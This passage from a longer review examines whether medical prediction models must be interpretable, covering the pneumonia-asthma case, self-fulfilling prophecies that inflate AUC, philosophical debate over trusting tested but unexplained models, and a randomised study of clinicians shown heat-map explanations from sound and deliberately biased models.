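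On 4,352 patients kept out of training, this model had the highest AUC of the five methods compared, 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression. Random forests and boosted trees, which are less interpretable, fell in between. The comparison did not include a neural network, but if the network from the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, its AUC would have been about 0.86, almost the same as the interpretable model's. This supports Rudin's view that interpretable models need not be less accurate.

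The graph for asthma showed the old pattern, with asthma lowering the predicted risk. A doctor could remove the effect by setting the term to zero, or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues estimate from 1989 hospital records that asthma lowered the odds of death from pneumonia by 20%. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, the predicted risk falls to about 8%, and setting the term to zero restores the 10%. This small correction would change the decision only for patients near the cut-off. The true risk at home could be much higher than 10%, but the records do not show how much higher, so a doctor who redraws the graph has to guess.

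The other graphs suggest that the researchers in the 1990s were right to worry about further patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, which the original project had not noticed. Lengerich and colleagues estimated the reduction in the odds of death at 18% for chronic lung disease and more than 30% for a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care.

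### Accurate on past records, wrong about who can go home

The following figures are invented. A hospital has treated 10,000 patients with pneumonia, and the last column shows how many would have died at home:

| Invented group | Patients | Past care | Deaths in the records | Deaths if sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1,000 | Intensive care | 20 (2%) | 150 (15%) |
| No asthma, mild pneumonia | 6,000 | Ordinary ward | 180 (3%) | 180 (3%) |
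| No asthma, severe pneumonia | 3,000 | Ordinary ward | 900 (30%) | 1,500 (50%) |

A model trained on these records predicts risks of 2%, 3% and 30% for the three groups. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC is 0.79. It would do equally well in an external validation at any hospital that has similar patients and also sends those with asthma to intensive care.

The hospital now sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 5%. Patients with mild pneumonia are as safe at home as on the ward, but 150 patients with asthma die instead of 20.

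A second model that predicted the risk at home would give the groups 15%, 3% and 50%, so patients with asthma would stay in hospital. But it would look slightly worse on the old records, because its AUC would be 0.788 instead of 0.794 and it would predict 150 deaths among patients with asthma when only 20 occurred. A team that chose between the two models by accuracy on past records would therefore pick the first, which is dangerous to act on.

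Similar patterns appear in more recent data. Lengerich and colleagues examined three sets of intensive care records from one hospital system, spanning three decades. In all three, patients with extremely high blood sodium (above 155 units) were less likely to die than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range, after the researchers adjusted for other risk factors. They attribute this to more aggressive treatment of the extreme cases. *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2026) reports that difficulty swallowing, anaemia and admission to intensive care were each associated with lower odds of death in hospital. It suggests that these associations also reflect the care patients received.

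### Two readings of the case

Caruana and colleagues conclude that opaque models can hide such patterns, and that medicine should prefer models that experts can inspect and edit. The philosopher Alex John London, who argues more broadly that medicine often has to rely on results it cannot explain, thinks the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. In his view, the mistake would have been to use it to choose whom to send home, a task on which nobody had tested it. As a prediction of how patients do under usual care, the low risk score could even be useful. It shows that patients with asthma do well under intensive treatment, so doctors could look for other groups who might benefit from more care than they normally get.

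Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, agree with London about the mistake. The model estimated how likely patients were to survive with hospital care, but doctors wanted to know how likely they were to survive without it. A 1997 paper from the original project explicitly assumed that the two probabilities would be similar for patients with a low risk of dying in hospital. That assumption was false for patients with asthma. Lasko and colleagues also criticise editing the asthma term, because the rest of the model still estimates survival with hospital care. In the invented example, an editor who corrected only the figure for asthma would leave the severe group's predicted risk of death at 30%, although half of them would die at home.

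London and Lasko seem right about what went wrong. Interpretability did not prevent the mistake, since logistic regression learned the same pattern. The rule also did not include intensive care. People recognised the problem because they already knew that asthma is dangerous and knew how hospitals treat it.

London's remedy, to use a model only for tasks on which researchers have tested it, is harder to apply. He says that with fuller data on treatment, even a simple model would learn how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. But the data would have to include enough patients with asthma who did not go to intensive care. If hospitals sent nearly all such patients there, researchers could find out what happens at home only by sending some patients home. Caruana's argument is strong here because the 1990s team was deciding which models were safe enough to enter a trial, and an interpretable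 model let them remove a known danger before any patient took part.

This advantage is smaller when the input is a breathing or ECG recording, because the model has no term labelled asthma for a doctor to remove.

### Predictions that help to make themselves true

In the invented pneumonia example, monitoring would eventually reveal a problem, because the model's AUC would fall from 0.79 to 0.71 once patients with asthma began to die at home. But *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises.

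In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and reserves the treatment for patients with the best prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to it.

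With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the result is:

| | Slow-growing tumour: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumour: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Because this model gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of two shares, the share of survivors it predicted would live and the share of those who died that it predicted would die. Before the change, both shares were 60%. Afterwards, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow-growing tumours (75%) and 80 of the 120 who died had fast-growing ones (67%), so the average was 71%. The new policy caused 20 more deaths within six months, and the AUC rose because the outcomes of the two tumour groups now differed more.

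Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a treatment harms nobody and doctors start to reserve it for patients with better predicted outcomes, the AUC cannot fall. This change may harm the patients who lose the treatment if everyone used to receive it, or benefit the patients who gain it if nobody did. A hospital that looks only at a rising AUC cannot tell which has happened.

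The proof assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no fact about the patient and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, which is simpler than practice in most hospitals. In simulations under the same assumptions, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 even though the treatment effects were not extreme. These results show that the AUC can mislead in plausible conditions, but not how often it does in practice.

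The same table, read from bottom to top, shows the opposite error. If a hospital that treated only slow-growing tumours starts treating fast-growing ones as well, twenty more patients survive and the AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

Calibration is more informative. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20% did. But a beneficial model also loses calibration, because doctors prevent some of the deaths it predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, under the same assumptions, that a model can be well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if doctors treat everyone as before or the changes in treatment have no effect on the outcome.

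Retraining the model on newer patients can make the harm worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model for deciding who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood. Hospitals offer ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they do not receive ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model gives similar patients a 0% chance. Even if ECMO improves enough to save some of them, the records will not show it, because these patients never receive the treatment.

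*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That could slow the cycle, though the hospital would have to record which decisions the model affected. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) points out that a prediction can also fulfil itself without changing the outcome. If a doctor withdraws treatment because a model predicts death, the patient may die sooner than necessary, or may have been certain to die anyway. The record is the same in both cases, so doctors cannot learn from it whether the treatment would have worked.

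### Studies that could detect the harm

To detect this kind of harm, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial. Such a trial randomises doctors or hospitals, whereas the ECG alert trial in Taiwan randomised individual patients. In the radiotherapy example, 80 of 200 patients would be alive at six months where doctors used the model, compared with 100 of 200 where they did not. Comparing a hospital's death rates before and after it adopts a model is weaker evidence, because other treatments may have changed at the same time.

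Such a trial can still miss harm to a small group. In the invented pneumonia example, sending the low-risk patients home raises the overall death rate from 11% to 12.3%. A trial would need roughly 9,500 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, and more if it randomised whole hospitals. Among patients with asthma, the death rate rises from 2% to 15%, and about 70 asthma patients in each arm would be enough to detect that increase. Researchers who knew that the model scored asthma as low risk could plan that comparison in advance and stop the trial early. With an opaque model, they might not know which group to watch.

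Balcarcel and colleagues add that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. They also discuss models that predict what would happen to a patient under a particular treatment. Such a model would estimate a pneumonia patient's risk in intensive care and at home, so a doctor could compare the two. Ideally, researchers would train it on data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, they must assume they have measured every important difference between patients who received a treatment and those who did not. The records must also include patients with asthma who stayed at home.

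## Aspirin, lithium and the argument for trusting what has been tested

Doctors have long used trials to justify treatments that nobody can explain. They prescribed aspirin and lithium for decades without knowing how either drug worked. Defenders of opaque models often argue that a well-tested model deserves the same trust.

### Two drugs whose mechanisms came late

The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for pain and fever for about 70 years before anyone knew why it helped. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane reported that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and swelling. Biochemists then found that it permanently disables the enzyme that makes them. The same enzyme helps blood to clot, which explains why small daily doses can prevent heart attacks.

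Lithium came into psychiatry partly through a mistake. In the 1940s John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, suspected that a toxic substance in the urine caused mania. While testing this idea, he injected guinea pigs with a lithium salt, chosen because it dissolves well. The animals became unusually calm, though the lithium may just have poisoned them. He then gave lithium to patients with mania and reported in 1949 that they improved. Randomised trials later confirmed that it prevents episodes of mania. Researchers have since found several enzymes in brain cells that lithium inhibits, but they still don't know which of these effects steadies a patient's mood.

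Doctors do understand some things about lithium, though. They know that the kidneys remove it from the body, that a dose slightly above the useful one is poisonous, and that a blood test can measure its level.

### Convincing theories that harmed patients

The philosopher Alex John London, who defended the pneumonia model's prediction about asthma, also points to cases where doctors could explain why a treatment should work but were wrong.

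In a radical mastectomy, the surgeon removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. The theory was that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. The operation was standard from the late 19th century until the 1970s, when randomised trials began to show that women who had less extensive surgery lived just as long.

In the 1990s, many women with advanced breast cancer received chemotherapy at doses high enough to destroy their bone marrow. Doctors reasoned that if ordinary doses shrank a tumour, much larger ones might eliminate it. They collected some of each patient's marrow or blood stem cells beforehand and returned them afterwards. Randomised trials eventually found that these women lived no longer than women who had ordinary chemotherapy, and the high-dose treatment killed some of the women who received it.

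London also cites a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped it early because the people who took the supplements developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate. London notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of the drugs that reach the last large trials fail there. Most of these drugs had a theory behind them, so a plausible mechanism is weak evidence that a treatment works.

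### London's argument

London's 2019 argument starts from Aristotle's observation that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people with theory alone. Somebody who knows that chicken is healthy, but not why, can give better advice than somebody who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes, but doctors rarely have such complete knowledge.

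The argument can be set out in five premises:

1. Medicine knows the causes of disease and the effects of drugs only in part, and many of its theories are uncertain or wrong.
2. In such a field, careful tests of results are better evidence than theories about why something should work.
3. Doctors may therefore use a treatment or a judgement that has passed such tests, even if nobody can explain it.
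4. Doctors who use a less accurate model than the best available one will miss more disease and order more unnecessary tests.
5. Following a model's calculation does not reveal causes, because interpretable models also learn associations. Interpretability therefore brings no assured benefit to make up for lost accuracy.

London concludes that a general rule requiring medical models to be interpretable or explainable is unjustified and could harm patients.

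Most of this is empirical. Researchers can measure how often theories fail in trials, how much accuracy an interpretable model loses and how much that loss harms patients. But the third premise is about what doctors may do to patients and what they owe them, which success rates alone can't settle. London thinks patients care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor knows why. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) cites a study of citizens' juries that gives this some support. Jurors were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields. That is relevant, but a doctor could still owe an explanation to a patient who wants one.

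London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", but only where nobody has shown that other benefits make up for the lost accuracy. His argument is no reason to choose an opaque model when an interpretable one is just as accurate, as Caruana's pneumonia model probably was. The argument matters most for recordings and images, where interpretable models are harder to build.

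London attaches four conditions:

- Regulators should limit a model to named tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular diseases.
- Developers should test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real hospitals, and look for the conditions in which its accuracy breaks down.
- Researchers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials that measure outcomes important to patients.
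- Hospitals should audit it and reassess its accuracy as medical practice changes.

Few models meet all of these conditions. The Parkinson's breathing model has had a good external test but apparently no trial in patient care. The ECG alert for the risk of death has had a randomised trial that counted deaths, but in only two hospitals. So even someone who accepts all five of London's premises should refuse to rely on most of these models for now.

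### Whether a trial needs a mechanism beside it

Some philosophers reject the second premise. In *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) draw on Federica Russo and Jon Williamson's theory that a causal claim needs evidence of both a statistical link and a mechanism. They conclude that whenever a doctor has to justify an intervention, a model's explanation should include a mechanism, or at least show what would have changed the result.

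If this meant knowing the mechanism in detail, nobody in 1960 could have justifiably claimed that aspirin relieves pain, which is hard to believe. The theory is more convincing for ordinary medical records, where a statistical link can have many sources. Asthma, for example, looked protective because patients with asthma received intensive care. Random assignment removes most sources other than the drug's own effect, so a trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows how. Mattioli and Pelillo's demand for a mechanism is much more reasonable for a model that has only been accurate on old records, because no random assignment has ruled out those other sources.

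### Reliability as a reason to believe a result

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask when a doctor has good reason to believe an opaque model's output. Their answer builds on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A child who sees rain through a window is justified in believing that it is raining, even though she doesn't know how eyes work. Durán and Jongsma imagine a model that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it usually gets the dose right, the staff are justified in believing its next result, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

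The formal version compares two probabilities:

P(next result is right | earlier results came from a reliable process) > P(next result is right | earlier results were luck)

Suppose two models have each been right about 18 of 20 patients. One has a 90% chance of being right about the next patient, while the other has been guessing between two equally likely answers and got lucky, so its chance is 50%. Testing can rule out luck fairly quickly, since a guesser would get at least 18 of 20 right in only about one in 5,000 tests of this size.

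But testing cannot rule out a shortcut as quickly as it rules out luck, because a shortcut keeps working on similar images. One of the COVID-19 networks was almost perfect on new images from its own dataset but much worse on images from another. It was reliable for images like those in the first dataset, as long as the labels and borders stayed the same. Any process belongs to many types, such as "reading chest X-rays" and "reading chest X-rays from these two Spanish collections", and its reliability depends on which type is being assessed. Philosophers call this the generality problem. A claim that a model is reliable is therefore incomplete until it specifies the patients, equipment and task, as London's first condition requires.

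Durán and Jongsma give four signs of reliability:

- The model's results agree with known answers and with new data.
- They also hold up when researchers vary its assumptions.
- Similar systems have a good record (failures count as well as successes).
- Experts in the field have examined the results and endorsed them.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) say in *Response to our reviewers* that this list is open and that they have not ranked its items. A model's estimate of its own uncertainty, for instance, could be another sign. Leaving the list open and unranked is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to apply. A hospital whose model agrees with known answers but has no record elsewhere could not use the theory to decide whether to trust the model.

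They also argue that explanations can't replace testing as a reason to trust a model. Suppose a second program reports that a model classified a mole as cancerous because of its size, shape and colour. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the second program, and if a third program has to supply it, that program needs justifying too, and so on without end. This is a good argument against relying on post hoc explanations alone, but it doesn't apply to interpretable models, which need no second program because the doctor can read the model itself. Durán and Jongsma reply to that proposal only briefly, asking whether insisting on such models would defeat the purpose of using AI. The pneumonia model suggests that it need not.

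*Response to our reviewers* also says that a doctor should be able to understand the input data and their quality, and to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure. This is easier with an X-ray than with a recording of a night's breathing, since a radiologist can see that an image is blurred but no doctor knows what Parkinson's disease looks like in a breathing trace.

Mattioli and Pelillo distinguish relying on something because of its past performance from trusting it, which for them involves knowingly accepting a risk. They say that a doctor needs sufficient reason to trust a model and that opacity undermines any such reason. Durán and Jongsma would answer that a record of reliability provides that reason. More data would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what counts as a good reason.

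Durán and Jongsma don't think a justified belief settles what to do. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would start antibiotics at once, because an infection could kill the baby. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups believe the model and put safety first, but they disagree about which risk is worse.

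### Trials of drugs and studies of accuracy

Doctors use aspirin and lithium because patients who took them got better, whereas most studies of medical AI only compare predictions with diagnoses. This weakens the analogy with drugs. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher Thomas Grote, who says that nobody can infer better outcomes for patients from better diagnostic accuracy.

A model with a high AUC and no trial is more like a drug known only to improve a laboratory measurement. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, because extra heartbeats were associated with sudden death. A randomised trial found that patients who took either of two such drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo.

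London replies that he already asks for prospective trials with meaningful outcomes. That requirement protects his argument, but it also means that accuracy alone doesn't justify using a model, even one that is more accurate than doctors. By his own figures, half of the drugs that reach the last large trials fail there after years of promising results, so many models with promising results on old records will probably fail in such trials too.

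Some models may not need a trial that counts deaths. If a model only replaces one way of measuring the heart's ejection fraction with an equally accurate one, and doctors already know how to treat patients with a low result, its accuracy may be enough. But when a model finds new kinds of patients, such as people who will develop Parkinson's disease in six years, nobody knows whether the treatments that help diagnosed patients would help them.

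### The same pill in another hospital

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of this debate, quotes several replies to London. One is that a trial of a model tells doctors less about other places than a trial of a drug does. A lithium tablet contains the same substance in Boston and Bangkok, but a model can do much worse even in another hospital in the same city. The example is a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because of poor lighting.

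Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) add in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, while many models change as they receive new data. A hospital can prevent this by freezing the model's weights, but it can't stop its patient population from changing. Véliz and colleagues imagine a district with a toxic factory, where a model correctly learns to treat doubtful scans as signs of severe cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may keep doing this, and some patients may have unnecessary operations.

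Harm from overtreatment is hard to notice. If a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have caused trouble, the patient recovers and the records show a success. Véliz and colleagues think that only a randomised trial could reveal the overtreatment. That seems slightly too strong, because national statistics sometimes show signs of it. After screening for thyroid cancer became common in South Korea, diagnoses rose enormously while deaths hardly changed. But a single hospital would rarely have enough patients to see such a pattern.

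Defenders can reply that drugs depend on circumstances too. London points out that patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials, so doctors have to guess how age or other illnesses will change a drug's effect. But a doctor who knows that the kidneys remove lithium will give less of it to a patient with failing kidneys, even though she can't say how it steadies mood. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the breathing model, so a hospital can't tell in advance whether a new mattress, a common sleeping pill or an outbreak of flu would change the scores.

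Researchers can retest models more easily than drugs. A hospital with stored recordings and reliable diagnoses can run a model on recordings from thousands of past patients in an afternoon, whereas repeating a drug trial takes years. London makes the related point that doctors' judgement is harder to evaluate and improve than a computer's. Local retesting would catch many failures caused by differences in equipment or patients. But it would not show whether the model still helps patients, and a hospital without reliable diagnoses couldn't do it.

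So the analogy with aspirin and lithium holds best for a frozen model that analyses a standard signal, such as an ECG, and that each hospital checks on its own patients. It is much weaker for a model that its developers keep updating or whose input depends on local equipment.

### What doctors owe patients

Lithium has also been used to argue the other side. Blackman and Veerapen quote the reply that a doctor who prescribes it knows which facts about the patient led her to choose it, such as the diagnosis. She can also look up whether the trials included people like this patient. If they included almost nobody of the patient's age, she might choose another drug and say why. A doctor who passes on an opaque model's recommendation doesn't know which facts about the patient led to it.

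This reply depends on the claim that doctors owe patients reasons. The American Medical Association's code of ethics gives patients the right to ask questions about their health and to have them answered. A lack of information also leads some patients to doubt an upsetting diagnosis and refuse treatment, and patients whose doctors answer all their questions are more likely to keep to a treatment. Someone who holds this view can still accept an opaque model when the doctor can confirm its suggestion herself, as a writer does with a spellchecker, or when a desperately ill patient has little to lose.

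An unexplained prediction leaves only some of a patient's questions unanswered. If an ECG model flags a patient for a weak heart, her doctor can tell her that about a third of flagged patients in one study turned out to have one, which is why the result is taken seriously. The doctor can also explain that an ultrasound scan will settle the matter. The doctor doesn't know what the model noticed in the heartbeat and has to say so, but this does the patient little harm because the scan will provide better reasons than the model could.

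The sepsis patient in bed 4 is in a harder position. No test can confirm his score that afternoon, so the score could be the only reason for giving him antibiotics. The doctor could still tell him how often such scores have been right, which is roughly what she would tell a patient about lithium. Whether that is enough is an ethical question. It seems enough for a short course of antibiotics, but a patient facing major surgery because of an unexplained score could reasonably ask for more.

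Blackman and Veerapen come to a similar view. They are persuaded by the case against opaque models that act autonomously, but not by the case against all opaque models. They complain that many authors write as if using a model meant using nothing else. They also compare opaque models with diagnoses of idiopathic disease (disease with no known cause). Doctors regularly make such diagnoses, and patients still consent to treatment. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a doctor can usually point to the symptoms and test results behind an idiopathic diagnosis, while a patient diagnosed by an opaque model may not learn what the diagnosis is based on.

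Opacity can also hide value judgements. Véliz and colleagues describe a model that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The patient can't tell whether the recommendation puts a longer life ahead of a less painful one, so she can't object to a priority she might not share. Durán and Jongsma reply that the threat to her autonomy comes from getting only one recommendation, and that a model should rank several treatments and provide their risks. This helps, but the ranking could depend on the same hidden value judgement. The developers could do more by saying what they trained the model to predict. If they trained it to maximise survival at five years, a doctor can warn a patient who cares more about pain without having to interpret the model's weights.

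Blackman and Veerapen describe Luciano Floridi as the figurehead of the camp opposed to London's. Floridi wants medical ethics to adopt explicability as a principle for AI, alongside the familiar four of autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* (2025) agrees and divides the principle into two questions, how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. A hospital can answer the second question for any model, however opaque, by naming the people responsible for choosing, testing and withdrawing it. Only the first question conflicts with London's conclusion. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications from six years and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

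### Questioning a colleague

London also argues that doctors already rely on opaque judgements, including their own. An experienced doctor who adjusts a treatment for an unusual patient draws on associations she may be unable to describe, and another doctor with the same facts might decide differently. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts that the brain is a black box, but points out that people can discuss a decision with their doctor and ask about the parts that matter to them.

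Defenders of opaque models answer that such conversations are less informative than they seem, because people often invent reasons after the fact. Hatherley and colleagues report this argument but also draw a distinction that helps to answer it. An explanation describes how somebody reached a judgement, while a justification gives reasons to think the judgement is good. Suppose a radiologist calls a scan suspicious on a hunch and, when a colleague asks why, points to a faint shadow. Even if the shadow played no part in her hunch, the colleague can look at it and decide whether it suggests cancer.

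A conversation can also change a doctor's decision. If a nurse mentions that a patient took a strong sedative last night, the doctor can see that this might explain the patient's slow breathing and reconsider. A model that has no input for sedatives will give the same score. This difference would remain even if doctors' explanations of their own reasoning were always false.

Durán and Jongsma compare opaque models with MRI scanners, which doctors use responsibly without fully understanding them. But other people understand how a scanner produces its image, and the radiologist can examine the image. A closer comparison would be a scanner that displayed only the word "tumour". Hospitals might be right to use such a machine if it had done well in trials, though they would want a second test before operating.

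### When a less accurate model does more good

Hatherley and colleagues challenge London's claim that giving up accuracy harms patients. They argue that a model helps only if doctors use it well, and that doctors may use an interpretable model better. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing that it performs well. People are more prone to this aversion when they are experts, when they have seen the program make a mistake, and when they find the program opaque. Doctors with an opaque model may well meet all three conditions.

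They also describe interviews with pathologists, some of whom wanted a program only to draw their attention to suspicious areas of a slide. One said it didn't have to be very accurate, because they would look at the area anyway. For this purpose, knowing why the program marked an area could be more useful than a few extra points of accuracy.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect on use would have to be:

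patients helped = sick patients × sensitivity × share of alarms that doctors follow up

In Tsai's trial of an ECG model in Taiwan, doctors ordered a heart scan for 37% of the flagged patients whose alerts they saw. Suppose an opaque model has a sensitivity of 90% and doctors follow up 37% of its alarms. An interpretable one has a sensitivity of 80%, but doctors follow up 42%:

- opaque model: 100 × 0.90 × 0.37 ≈ 33 patients
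- interpretable model: 100 × 0.80 × 0.42 ≈ 34 patients

An increase of five percentage points in follow-up would therefore make up for a loss of ten points in sensitivity. This assumes that doctors follow up true and false alarms at the same rate and that the two models raise the same number of false alarms. The interpretable model would do better if its explanations helped doctors recognise false alarms, but it could do worse if they made false alarms more persuasive.

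This makes Hatherley and colleagues' argument plausible, but it doesn't show that doctors respond in this way. The death-risk alerts in Taiwan gave no reasons, and physicians still gave flagged patients more intensive care. Doctors may also trust programs too much. Véliz and colleagues hope transparency would give some protection against this, but they call it an open empirical question whether opaque models make the problem worse. Experiments in which clinicians see explanations provide direct evidence on that question.

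Hatherley and colleagues don't want to ban opaque models, and London allows for a less accurate model if its other benefits are large enough. They still disagree, mostly about who has to provide the evidence. London wants people who prefer the simpler model to show that it brings extra benefits, while Hatherley and colleagues think nobody should assume that the more accurate model does. A trial that randomly assigned care teams to one model or the other and measured patient outcomes would provide the evidence both sides ask for.

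### Today's patient and future patients

The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* reports that Pierce and colleagues argue that accuracy is enough for decisions about a doctor's current patient. In their view, the best reason to want a scientific explanation is that it could improve the care of future patients.

The history of aspirin mostly supports the argument for trusting what has been tested. People who took it for headaches in 1950 were little worse off for not knowing about prostaglandins. Later patients gained a good deal from the discovery, which helped researchers understand how aspirin prevents clots and design new drugs. Similarly, finding the cue that the breathing model uses might help researchers build a cheaper test or learn how Parkinson's disease affects the brainstem. But the argument applies only to models that have already passed the right tests. If a model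 may rely on the effects of drugs that diagnosed patients take, knowing the cue also matters to undiagnosed patients, who don't take those drugs and might be wrongly cleared.

Knowing a mechanism doesn't remove the need for trials either. In the 1990s, researchers found a second form of the enzyme that aspirin blocks. This form is active mainly in inflammation, so companies designed painkillers to block only that form and spare the stomach. One, rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx), caused fewer serious stomach problems than an older painkiller, but its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

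## What happens when clinicians are shown an explanation

A hospital can display a post hoc explanation next to an opaque model's prediction, hoping that doctors will follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether this works in a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023. They showed clinicians predictions from a reasonably accurate model and from models deliberately trained to be biased.

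### Sound and biased predictions

The patients in the study had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs fail to put enough oxygen into the blood or remove enough carbon dioxide. The clinicians used each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

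The explanations were heat maps of the X-rays. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted low bone density, which is common at that age but not a sign of pneumonia.

Without any model, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73%. McKnight's Senior Living reports how it changed with each kind of help:

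| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Sound model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Sound model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 |

Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the whole field, cites the 9.1-point fall as evidence against explanations. The critique is right that the heat maps did not help clinicians recognise the bias, but the study does not show that they did any harm, because accuracy fell further without them.

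A biased prediction cost the clinicians much more than a sound one gained them. If bias misleads a model for a share q of patients, the overall change in accuracy without heat maps is:

change = 2.9 × (1 − q) − 11.3 × q

This reaches zero when q is about 20%, or about 33% with heat maps, but the study can't establish that the two figures really differ. Models like these would stop being useful if bias made their predictions wrong for roughly a fifth to a third of patients.

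To reject the biased pneumonia model, a clinician had to notice that the coloured area lay over bone, work out that the model was responding to bone density, realise that this indicated age, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased. Each participant also saw only a few predictions, and would have had a better chance of spotting the pattern after seeing the same bones highlighted in twenty elderly patients.

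The researchers suggest that training or written explanations might work better. It is also unclear how far the results apply on a ward, where clinicians can examine the patient and order more tests but may have less time to study a heat map.

### How software computes a heat map

The simplest heat maps use the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write it as:

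map = ∂S/∂x

where S is the score and x is the image. For a model with only two pixels and the score 5x₁ + 0.1x₂, the map would be (5, 0.1), so the first pixel would be bright and the second dark.

A gradient-based map can miss a feature whose effect on the score has already reached its maximum. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as the density of a shadow on an X-ray rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the shadow's density is 3, a small change in density doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero and the map doesn't highlight the shadow, even though removing it would reduce the score to 0.

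A method called integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image x₀, such as a completely black one, and changing it gradually into the real image:

map = (x − x₀) × average gradient along the way

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 afterwards, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying by the density of 3 gives the shadow a value of 1, which is correct. But the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline image already had a shadow of density 2, the shadow would get no credit.

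GradCAM, another common method, uses the gradient at one of the network's later layers, where each number summarises a patch of the image. Its maps therefore show coarse blobs rather than fine outlines.

Even an accurate heat map does not identify the cue the model used, since a bright patch over the lung could come from pneumonia, a chest tube or the texture of one scanner's images. Researchers have used heat maps to find new cues in the retina and shortcuts in X-ray models, but they could run further experiments on a suspicious patch, which a doctor looking at a single patient's map usually can't do.

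### Scrambling the model

If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputing the map each time.

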